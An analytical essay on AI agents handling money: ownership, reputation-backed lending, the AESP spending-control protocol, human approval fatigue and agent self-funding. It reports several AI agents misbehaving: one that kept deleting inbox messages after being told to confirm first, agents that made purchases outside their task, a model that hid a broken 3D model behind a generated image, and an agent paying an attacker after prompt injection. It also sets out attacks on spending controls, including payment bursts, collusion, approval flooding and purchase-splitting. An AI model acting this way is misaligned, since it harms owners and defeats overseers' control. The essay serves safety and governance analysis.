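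Xu is right that banks would turn away an agent with no one behind it. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, before software can be a counterparty in traditional finance, somebody must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, obtain permissions and settle who is liable. The translation company could do this for its agent, but the ownerless agent has no legal identity to check. The barrier is therefore a reason to use blockchains if one has already decided that agents should have no owner, but it doesn't justify that decision.

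*Agent-to-Agent Finance* considers the same obstacles but recommends "bounded autonomy", in which a person or institution remains the legal principal and the aim is to expand what agents can safely do for that principal. Payments could use a blockchain where that helps and ordinary finance otherwise.

Small payments are a stronger argument for blockchains, since card fees make a five-cent purchase impractical. But Xu also proposes bundling many tiny payments into a single settlement to save on blockchain fees, and a company can do the same with a card. It could buy $50 of credit from a data supplier and let its agent spend a tenth of a cent at a time. At Stripe's standard rate, the card fee would be $1.75, or 3.5%. This would work badly for an agent that buys once from each of a hundred suppliers, because the company would have to prepay all of them. Blockchains have an advantage in that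 case, whether or not the agent has an owner.

Xu acknowledges that agents can act within milliseconds, whereas blockchains generally take seconds or minutes to agree on a transaction. Xu writes that current blockchain designs have to sacrifice high volume, speed or security. Some of the fastest machine trading may therefore need the conventional systems that Xu wants agents to leave behind.

### The efficiency argument

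*Machine economies* (Hartwich, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) offers a different reason to take people out of the market. It begins with the Coase theorem, which holds that, under certain conditions, bargaining leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome without outside intervention. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

Suppose two agents want the same hour on a processor. The hour is worth 40 cents to the translation agent and 90 cents to an agent that forecasts the weather. If the translation agent has the right to the hour, it can sell that right for, say, 60 cents, and both gain. If the forecasting agent already has the right, no sale takes place. Either way, the forecasting agent uses the processor.

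The theorem requires clear property rights that the parties can trade, rational participants, perfect information and low transaction costs. It also requires no wealth effects, meaning that becoming richer or poorer does not change how a participant spends. People often fail to meet these conditions. Hartwich and colleagues argue that software could come closer, because programmers can give it consistent goals and stable preferences. They distinguish four types of machine economy by who trades and who governs.

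| Who trades | Who governs | Example | Obstacles to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and people | People | Neighbours trading solar power through an automatic auction | Buyers said they would pay extra for green power but never bid extra |
| Machines only | People | High-frequency trading | Some traders get information sooner, and courts act slowly |
| Machines and people | Machines | Automated exchanges for cryptocurrency | Those who add transactions to the blockchain can reorder them for profit |
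| Machines only | Machines | Robots from several countries cooperating in space | Countries keep secrets, and machine governance is undeveloped |

Hartwich and colleagues see a high potential for efficiency when people neither trade nor govern, but this type is mostly theoretical. The two examples where only machines trade also differ from the others in ways besides the lack of human traders. A stock exchange, for instance, has standard products and a central list of orders, which would make trading easier for anyone.

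Even if machines bargain more efficiently, they don't have to own anything to do so. In the processor example, two companies could hold the rights and let their agents negotiate, and the hour would still go to the forecaster. The Coase theorem assumes that every right has a clear owner, and a company that can go to court is a clearer owner than software without legal status.

Independence could make one of the conditions, the absence of wealth effects, harder to meet. An ownerless agent that stops when its money runs out has good reason to behave differently with $5 left than with $500. It might accept a bad price to pay for another day of computing, or take a gamble it would otherwise refuse. An agent backed by a company can go on trading normally, because the company can cover a week of losses.

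Language-model agents are also less certain to be rational than older trading programs seemed to be. Hartwich and colleagues had in mind software with fixed, consistent goals, but prompt injection can divert a language model from its goals. Pareto efficiency doesn't depend on who ends up with the money. An economy in which agents owned almost everything could be Pareto efficient if giving people more would leave some agent with less.

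### What a smart contract can judge

Automatic settlement works best when a computer can check everything that was promised. Minarsch and colleagues' competition was an ideal case because the agents exchanged one set of digital tokens for another, and the contract could verify both. Automatic settlement also suits calculations whose answers can be checked.

A translated lease is harder to check automatically. The payment contract can confirm that a file arrived, and perhaps that a particular program produced it inside sealed hardware, but it can't check whether the translation gives the tenant the right to leave after two years or three. If payment requires the customer's approval, a dishonest customer can keep the translation and refuse to pay. But if the contract pays as soon as a file arrives, a dishonest translator can submit nonsense.

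Someone else could review the work, but a human reviewer would probably charge more than the $3 at stake. An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the translator or belong to the same operator. Xu calls part of this difficulty "Oracle Problem 2.0" (an oracle is a service that reports outside facts to a blockchain). Xu mostly gives physical examples, such as deliveries and maintenance, and calls for new kinds of oracle without describing one that would work.

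In 1988, Miller and Drexler suggested that an unknown program could win trust by posting a cash bond, but noted that both sides would need to trust third parties to hold the bond and to judge the work. A smart contract can replace the party that holds the bond, but it still needs a judge. A conventional contract at least lets the losing side go to court.

### Reputation as collateral

An independent agent that starts with nothing has trouble borrowing because it has no assets for a lender to seize. Xu proposes "reputation capital", a score that the agent builds from completed jobs and pledges as collateral. If the agent fails to repay, the penalty is damage to its reputation.

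This works only if losing the reputation costs more than repaying the debt. Suppose the translation agent earns a surplus of $10 a day. If it defaults, it abandons its identity and creates another. It then earns no surplus for 20 days, until it has won enough trust to earn $10 a day again. The new identity therefore costs it 20 × $10 = $200.

If the agent owes $150, it should repay, because defaulting would leave it $50 worse off. If it owes $500, it gains $300 by disappearing. A lender with no other security should lend it no more than $200, including interest, however good its score.

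The limit could easily be lower. If the agent's surplus recovered steadily over the 20 days instead of returning all at once at the end, defaulting would cost only about $100. The agent could also build up a second identity while still trading under the first, then switch with almost no loss. If customers insisted on 200 days of good work, though, the limit would rise to $2,000. Reputation can support a loan when it is slow to build and hard to copy, but that delay would also keep honest new agents out of a market that Xu wants to open to everyone.

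A bank can also sell the house if a borrower defaults on a mortgage, whereas a lender gets nothing when an agent abandons its reputation.

Some evidence of how open reputation systems work in practice comes from ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and lets agents register identities and receive public feedback. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service.

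The feedback was even less reliable. The researchers looked for signs of Sybil behaviour, in which one party poses as many, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Once they removed feedback from these reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no feedback left. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, highlights their finding that more than 98% of feedback records contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

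Posting a review on Base typically cost about a quarter of a cent, so a thousand reviews would cost about $2.70. If fake reviews could restore the translation agent's business in a day, a new identity would cost it $12.70 instead of $200, and the agent would profit by defaulting on almost any loan.

Xu wants scores to come from verifiable work, so ERC-8004's problems are not a direct test of the proposal. Lenders could refuse to count reviews without proof of payment, but that proof would not show that a real customer was involved. An agent can hire itself from a second wallet, creating circular payments much like the x402 ones that Ling and colleagues traced. Each fake job would cost little more than the transaction fee, because the agent would be paying itself.

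ERC-8004 identities are also tokens that their holders can sell. A buyer could take over an identity with a good record and borrow against work that someone else did. A lender could perhaps hold the token as collateral and sell it if the agent defaulted. The lender would recover something, but the new holder's customers would be relying on a record that the new holder didn't earn.

Miller and Drexler distinguished reputation systems that help customers avoid bad traders from those that help them find good ones. The first kind fails when a trader can easily adopt a new name. Xu's proposed "negative credentials", which would permanently record an agent's misconduct, have this problem because the agent can leave the record behind with its old identity.

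A cash deposit would be more secure than a score. Xu suggests deposits to cover damage that agents cause, and they could work well for that. But they don't solve the borrowing problem, because an agent that can deposit $500 has little need to borrow $500.

*AgentValve* instead uses networks in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. An attacker can create any number of fake identities in its own part of the network without increasing the total trust that honest agents extend to that part. This limits the damage from fake identities without requiring government documents. However, a newcomer still needs an established participant to trust it first. For a new agent, the obvious candidate is the person or company that created it, which brings back the sponsor that Xu wanted to remove.

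### Whether Xu's safeguards fit with independence

Xu wants limits on how agents spend their money. An agent whose training stops it from doing something harmful could pay a person to do it instead, or bribe someone to disable a security control. The paper therefore suggests restricting what agents can buy, so that an agent might be free to pay for computing but not for human labour. Large transactions would need approval from several independent parties, and independent auditors would certify agents before they could enter certain markets. These rules would supplement the emergency pauses and the kill-switches for critical infrastructure, which would remain under human jurisdiction.

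Some of this is compatible with ownership. A person still owns the money in a bank account that a court has frozen, and an electrician who owns a business still has to obey the grid operator. An agent could likewise own its earnings while people kept the power to shut off the equipment it worked on.

The safeguards fit less well with decoupling. Somebody must have the technical power to pause an agent's wallet, and somebody must decide which auditors to recognize. An agent could avoid the pause by using a wallet without that feature, so the pause would work only if other traders refused to deal with such wallets. Anyone could still create a key, but having one wouldn't guarantee the ability to trade. The agents would resemble licensed businesses under a regulator, a coherent arrangement that still relies heavily on human institutions.

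It is also unclear whether people or agents would have final authority. Xu gives DAOs of agents the power to change the rules of every layer below them. If the emergency pause is one of those rules, agents could vote to weaken it. People could prevent this by exempting the pause from agents' votes, but Xu does not say which decisions would be exempt.

Xu proposes building limits into the system's own rules to stop wealth from accumulating in a few hands, but here too agents could exploit how easy it is to create identities. If the limit were $1 million per identity, an agent with $5 million could comply by dividing it among five wallets. To enforce the limit, someone would have to know which wallets belong to the same agent, and a system that lets anyone create an identity without approval does not provide that information.

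## Keeping agents under human-set spending rules

Xu's design does not specify who would enforce a spending limit or an emergency pause. Wang's protocol, AESP, gives that power to the human principal before the agent makes its first payment.

### How AESP ties an agent to its owner

Suppose the manager of the translation company sets up its agent with AESP. The manager holds a passphrase and a master secret written as a list of words. The software calculates the agent's signing key from these and the agent's number. The same inputs always produce the same key, so the manager can regenerate it if the server fails. The key stays inside a separate signing module, and the agent's only access to that module is to send it requests.

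Next, the manager signs a certificate for the agent. It lists what the agent may do (such as make payments or negotiate), the largest payment it may make on its own, the blockchains it may use and an expiry date. It also contains a hash of the agent's spending rules, which Wang calls a policy, so the module can detect and refuse altered rules.

Before signing a payment, the module runs eight checks on it, including its size and the running total for the month. All eight are simple comparisons that involve no language model, so planted text that fools the agent has no effect on them. An agent can have several policies, perhaps one for everyday suppliers and another for the annual tax bill, and a payment needs to pass only one of them. A broad policy that the manager has forgotten about can therefore let through payments that all the others would reject.

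AESP has three levels of approval. A payment goes through automatically if it passes all eight checks under at least one policy. If no policy allows it, the manager receives a request on their phone with the reason for the failure, and can approve, refuse or change the payment. The request expires if nobody answers within 30 minutes. The third level requires a fingerprint or face scan for the changes that loosen a policy most, such as raising a spending limit or clearing the list of approved payees, which lets the agent pay anyone.

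Oddly, raising the daily limit from $500 to $501 takes a fingerprint, but approving a single $5,000 payment to a stranger takes only an ordinary confirmation, because the payment doesn't change the policy.

If the manager freezes the agent, the module rejects the agent's pending requests and blocks new ones, even after a restart. But a freeze can't recall a payment the module has already signed or money already in an escrow contract.

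Agents can have sub-agents, up to five levels deep. Suppose the translation agent may spend $500 a day and wants two sub-agents, one for French and one for Spanish, with $200 a day each. The manager must sign a certificate for each. The module reserves the $400 out of the parent's budget, and the sub-agents' spending counts against the parent's limits. All three together can never spend more than $500 a day, so a hijacked agent can't raise its spending limit by creating sub-agents. Sub-agents' failed requests always go to the manager, so the parent can't approve them. Donnat's accumulating agent, which grew by creating sub-agents freely, would have needed a human signature for each one, as would a harmless agent that wanted a new helper every few minutes.

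### The reference policy at work

Wang's paper includes a reference policy for testing. Its limits are in units of a single asset, assumed here to be dollars. The table applies the policy to three cases. In each, the translation agent holds $6,000, made its first payment months ago and has spent nothing this month or in the past week.

| Check | Rule | $40 for computing at 10:15 | $60 for a glossary at 14:00 | Five payments of $100 from 09:00 |
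|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size | At most $100 per payment | Pass | Pass | Pass, at exactly $100 each |
| 2. Time | 09:00 to 21:00 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Payee | One of ten approved payees | Pass | Fail, the publisher isn't on the list | Pass |
| 4. Blockchain | One of three | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| 5. Method | One of four types of transaction | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| 6. First payment | A human reviews the first payment under the policy | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
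| 7. Balance | At least $10 must remain | Pass, $5,960 remains | Not reached | Pass, $5,500 remains |
| 8. Budget | $500 in 24 hours, $2,000 in seven days, $5,000 in a calendar month | Pass | Not reached | Pass, at exactly $500 |
| Result | | Signed at once | Sent to the manager | All five signed within seconds |

The sixth check applies only to the agent's first payment under a policy, not to its first payment to each payee, so the agent could later pay the other nine payees without any review.

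The burst of five payments could come from an attacker who has hijacked the agent. The module reserves each amount as it approves it, so sending all five at once wouldn't get a sixth through. But the first $500 is spent before the manager can respond. If the wallet had held only the $500 from the earlier example, the balance check would have stopped the fifth payment.

A hijacked agent can lose at most $500 in any 24 hours. At that rate it reaches the weekly limit of $2,000 after four days and can't spend again until the first day's payments are a week old. If the hijack began on the first of the month and nobody noticed, the agent would reach the $5,000 limit on the sixteenth.

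AESP's monthly limit follows the calendar, while its daily and weekly limits cover the preceding 24 hours and seven days. Over 30 days running from the middle of one month to the middle of the next, the loss could therefore reach $9,000, from four weeks at $2,000 and two more days at $500. AESP also keeps separate totals for each asset and counts the same stablecoin on two blockchains as two assets, so if the company allowed $500 a day on each of three blockchains, the daily maximum would be $1,500.

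These figures hold only if the manager approves no spending beyond the limits. An attacker would not necessarily receive the money, because every payment goes to one of the ten approved payees. To benefit, the attacker would have to control one of them or buy something useful from one, such as computing time. A list that included a large marketplace would offer much less protection than a list of ten small suppliers.

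### What the guarantee depends on

AESP is meant to guarantee that no payment outside the policy is signed unless a human has seen it. This guarantee holds only if every signing request passes through the policy engine, the part of the module that runs the checks. The protocol can't enforce that routing by itself, so whoever installs it has to. If the agent's own program can call the signing functions directly, a hijacked agent can skip all eight checks.

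Wang recommends putting the engine, the spending records and the signing functions into one isolated process. That process reads the amount and payee from the transaction itself, since a hijacked agent could describe a $5,000 payment as a $50 one. It also stores its records where the agent can't change them, because an agent that could reset the day's total could get around its daily limit. Minarsch and colleagues separated their Decision Maker from the rest of the agent in much the same way, but it had no human to refer doubtful payments to.

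A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is far weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Wang admits that AESP does not fully deal with bursts, collusion or approval fatigue. An attacker who knows the opening time can queue payments for 09:00 and spend the whole day's budget in seconds. Collusion works because the engine checks each agent separately. Attackers who control both the translation agent and an approved glossary seller can have the agent buy a worthless file for $90, and the payment will look normal. To exploit approval fatigue, an attacker floods the manager with requests until the manager stops examining them. In Wang's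 example, 50 requests arrive in 30 minutes, leaving 36 seconds for each. AESP doesn't yet limit how many requests an agent can send.

Nobody has shown how well the protocol works in practice. The software's 208 automated tests check only that the code follows its specification. Wang's paper also describes an evaluation with 1,500 invented requests but reports no results. Of these requests, 500 are legitimate and 1,000 are unauthorised. About 950 of the unauthorised requests break at least one rule, and about 50 obey every rule but form a suspicious pattern, such as a burst. Wang's targets are to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests automatically, to block or query at most 5% of the legitimate ones, and to add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment.

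The protocol as published can't meet the 90% target for automatic blocking. Wang counts a request as automatically blocked only if the software rejects it without human involvement. But the published algorithm can only output "approved" or "review required", so it never rejects a payment by itself. All 950 rule-breaking requests would go to a human, the other 50 would be approved, and the automatic blocking rate would be zero.

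One of the simpler systems that Wang plans to use for comparison would meet the target. It runs the same eight checks but drops every payment that fails, so it should block about 95% of unauthorised requests. That result would still be weak evidence of how well it stops real attacks, because Wang designed most of these requests to break the rules that the checks enforce.

The mismatch matters because Wang acknowledges that if the human approves everything without looking, only automatic blocking protects the money. Under the published algorithm, the checks would stop no requests in that case. To prevent 900 of the 1,000 unauthorised requests, the human would have to refuse about 95% of the 950 that reached them.

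Wang may also have a commercial interest in the protocol. The paper gives a contact address at AceChain, and the software's reference version is built to work with a settlement service called Yault.

### Credentials and payment mandates

AESP's checks run on the buyer's side, so a seller can't see whether they took place. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that an agent would show to the services it uses. A service could use the credential to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people give a calendar app access to their account without sharing their password.

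They use buying a flight as an example. A traveller could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within budget, but would then be relying on the agent not to misuse the card or overspend. Instead, the traveller could authorise the agent at particular booking sites, which would store the card and enforce the limit. This protects the traveller even if the agent's software fails, provided the booking site actually checks the limit.

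Chains of agents are harder to handle. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once it is issued, and that passing authority from one agent to another requires nested tokens. They want each agent in a chain to pass on less authority than it received, and permissions to depend on conditions that the system checks at the time, such as an expiry after ten seconds. AESP's budgets for sub-agents follow the same principle, but only among agents with the same owner. If the translation agent hires an editing agent from another company, the editing agent's spending falls under its own owner's policy.

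Payment companies use a related device called a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has separate mandates for the checkout (the goods and terms) and the payment. Each can be open or closed. If the user is present, they approve closed mandates, which contain a hash of the exact checkout that the seller signed. If the seller later changed the order, the hash would be different. If the user will be away, they sign open mandates, for example for any direct flight to Lisbon under $300, and the agent completes the purchase later.

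Wagman objects that a signature proves what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood it or acted in the user's interest. Agents' permissions still consist mostly of price limits, dates and product details. Wagman wants mandates to also include the user's priorities and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That rule would be easy to check if sellers clearly labelled which fares are refundable, but a request for "a hotel with some character" would be hard to check. Who should pay for an authorised but bad purchase is a separate legal question.

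ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to be present, and the card network issues the payment token only after the user's approval is recorded, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card networks seem ready to give agents more autonomy. In June 2026, Visa announced that it would connect its network to ChatGPT and outlined spending limits and fraud controls for purchases that agents initiate (Quartz, 2026). *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) described purchases without human approval. The wallet that OpenAI released five months after Visa's announcement still requires the user to approve every purchase.

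Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and mandates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Mastercard has also launched a service for machine-speed payments of fractions of a cent, ConductAtlas (2026) reports. People can control these payments only through limits set in advance.

The x402 protocol records less than any of these. Its signed authorisation shows that someone or something with the key agreed to pay a certain price, but not whether a person wanted the purchase. An owner who wants to limit x402 payments has to do so before they are signed, in the wallet or in software such as AESP.

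None of these systems depends much on whether a mistake can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, includes reversibility among eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. It favours stricter control of a financial trade than of drafting an email. AESP's eight checks do not distinguish between $90 of refundable computing credit and a non-refundable $90 licence.

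Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains in which every agent obeys any instruction that breaks no explicit rule. Suppose a manager tells one agent to get a lease translated "as soon as possible", and that agent tells a second that cost doesn't matter. The second agent then pays triple for a rush service, which is still within its spending limit. Tomašev and colleagues would design agents to notice such ambiguity and either question the instruction or ask a human, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". Wang presents AESP as an implementation of many of their ideas, but this one requires judgement, which AESP's eight comparisons can't provide. If the agent has to provide that judgement, the safeguard fails when the agent is hijacked.

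More questions from agents also mean more work for people. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, but they give no number. The load could grow quickly even if agents meet Wang's 5% target. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate purchases a day at 40 cents each stays within the $500 limit, but at 5% it could send its owner 50 needless requests a day, or about one every 14 minutes between 09:00 and 21:00. Ten such agents would send one about every 86 seconds.

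### Whether people read what they approve

A person who approves payments without the time or knowledge to judge them doesn't control those payments, whatever the protocol guarantees. The best evidence on how people treat approval requests comes from programming, where agents have long had to ask permission before running commands.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50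 or more requests.

Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people might take more care with their own money. But a fraudulent payment could look ordinary, so it might be harder to spot than the command in the study, which was meant to be obviously dangerous.

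Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In the much smaller study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away.

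Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Another 31 involved permission requests that gave the user too little information, such as a request to run a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. These counts don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions that used it went well.

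In Yan's experiment, which is closer to shopping, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases in August 2026. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

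People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group with the AI model. This was mostly because they put off the decision. For spending money, 31 of the 35 chose "ask". When the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two thirds of the time, compared with 40% for those who judged every action.

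The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" got no requests, so only the more permissive people answered. For purchases, this can't explain the whole gap. Of the 31 people the agent asked about the $12 insurance, 19 approved it. Even if the four who weren't asked had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54% (19 of 35), compared with 35% in the group that judged every action. The money was imaginary, though, and some participants may simply have wanted insurance.

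AESP resembles the third group's system, but with a more detailed rule for "allow" and no "never". If its users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would refuse about 129 of the 950 rule-breaking payments in Wang's planned evaluation. Approving payments may be easier than approving computer commands, but users would have to refuse about seven times as many to reach the 90% target.

### Asking less often

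The objection is strongest against the review step, because fixed limits don't need anyone's attention. The $500 daily limit applies even when the manager is asleep. Unanswered requests expire, so ignoring a request is safer than approving it just to dismiss it.

AESP could use this better by refusing some payments outright. The company might let the manager approve a payment of up to $300 to a new supplier, but have the module reject anything larger until someone used a fingerprint to authorize a policy change. A careless tap could then cost $300 instead of the whole balance. Yan's participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, which suggests that owners wouldn't set such limits unprompted. The software's vendors would probably have to include firm limits by default.

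People could also approve plans instead of single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, but they at least seem to read them. The translation agent could present its suppliers and expected costs for the coming month, and the manager could spend ten minutes reviewing them instead of three seconds on each of 200 payments. But an attacker might hijack the agent after the manager approves the plan, so the module would still have to check each payment against it.

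Better approval requests would give people more of the knowledge they lack. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed coding agents and found that many show only the raw command, on one line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user originally asked for and showing what the action would do in combination with earlier ones. The combined effect matters for payments because an agent can split a purchase. If a manager doesn't want an agent to buy a $300 software licence, the agent could still buy it in three instalments of $100, each within the limit. A useful request before the third payment would show that it completes the purchase.

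The most radical reply is to take routine approval away from people. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let through only six that the testers had refused, so adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The check blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to find another way, involving the user only if the agent gets stuck. Blocking matters because people may approve risky actions that are referred to them. In Yan's study, the AI model correctly referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and the participants approved 46% of them anyway.

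With such a check, the owner still decides what the agent is for and how much it may spend, but a model that somebody else trained judges the individual actions. The model will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's check still missed 7% of the attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, after Anthropic had strengthened it against them. Persuasion has no effect on AESP's comparisons, but they can't detect a bad bargain, so the two would work best together, with the model judging payments inside limits it can't change. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For an agent with a wallet, that would mean the manager reviewing only the few payments that are both large and irreversible.

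## Whether AI agents can pay for themselves

Besides setting spending rules and requiring approval, an owner can usually stop an agent by no longer paying for its model and server. An owner would lose this control over an agent that covered its own costs.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day, at least equals its costs:

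E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue. The costs, in order, are running the AI model (inference), outside tools and data, servers and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and failed attempts.

Suppose the translation agent takes 20 jobs a day at $3 each. Each day, it spends $8 on running the model, $6 on glossaries and other tools, $20 on the server, $1 on transaction fees and $7 on failed attempts, for a total of $42. If customers accept all 20 translations, the agent earns $60 and has $18 left. If they pay only for work they accept, it breaks even at 14 accepted jobs, so up to 30% of its work can be rejected before it loses money. Losing orders would reduce its profit less than rejections would, because every cost except the server would fall too. If all its work were accepted, the agent would need only 11 jobs a day to cover its costs.

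An agent that exactly breaks even on average will eventually have a run of losses long enough to empty its wallet, however much it started with. It needs to earn more than it spends on average, and the more uneven its income, the larger the reserve it needs.

One mistake can also wipe out years of earnings. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. The translation agent would need 68 years to earn that much at $18 a day. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had injected a command.

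An agent can meet the condition no matter how it earns its money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer did not intend this. They expect safety training to make this less likely, but not to rule it out.

### Selling freelance work

The most direct evidence on whether agents can sell skilled work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's 240 projects come from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and include 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The projects were worth $633 on average, with a median of $200, and half took a person more than 11.5 hours. Human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept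 the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of its projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 21.25% on Scale Labs' leaderboard. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest score, 41.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

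If an agent attempts every project and clients pay only for work that passes, its expected income per attempt is the pass rate multiplied by the average price of $633. The table compares this income with the most that the testers allowed each agent to spend on a project.

| Agent | Projects passed | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
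| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $150, if the cap has not changed |

This assumes that agents pass expensive projects as often as cheap ones, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates did not fall for projects that take humans longer. The testers also set the caps high enough that most attempts would cost less than the cap. Fable 5 may therefore have been able to cover its model costs, and Fable 5.2 probably could with plenty to spare. If every attempt cost the full cap, the weaker Opus 4.8 would have done better than Fable 5, because its cap was only a third as high.

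An agent with a small reserve could still go broke before making a sale. At $150 an attempt, an agent with $500 can afford three attempts. It would fail all three about 60% of the time with Fable 5's pass rate, and about 20% of the time with Fable 5.2's.

An agent could improve its odds by choosing its jobs. When the benchmark appeared, agents did best at audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But to choose well, an agent has to recognise which work it does badly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human experts, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the experts passed only 6.25%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had covered up a malformed 3D model of a bathroom by submitting a picture from an image generator. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, which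 preferred their own output to better work by people.

The benchmark also leaves out the early parts of a freelancer's job, such as finding the client and writing the brief, and it excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that such tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. Hong tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The best agent passes 45.9% of the 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

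These tests may set a higher standard than an agent needs to meet to cover its costs. A café owner who can't afford a $200 logo might be happy with a slightly clumsy one for $20, and an agent that spent $5 making it would earn a profit.

Prices are a more serious difficulty, because the $633 average is what people charged. If a person charges $200 for a job that costs $50 to do with a model, another agent can offer to do it for $60, or the client can use the model directly. Competition would push the price towards the cost of running the model. Qu and colleagues expect agents to drive down freelancers' pay for standard digital tasks, and the agents would undercut one another too. An agent without an owner would have no obvious price advantage over a company's agent running on the same model.

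### Running a shop

The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of the work of running a business, such as setting prices and bargaining with customers. In 2025 Anthropic tested an AI agent on this work in Project Vend, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves.

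The shop lost money. The agent didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and for a while told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. In a second phase later that year, newer models mostly stopped selling at a loss, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. They did better partly because Anthropic made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

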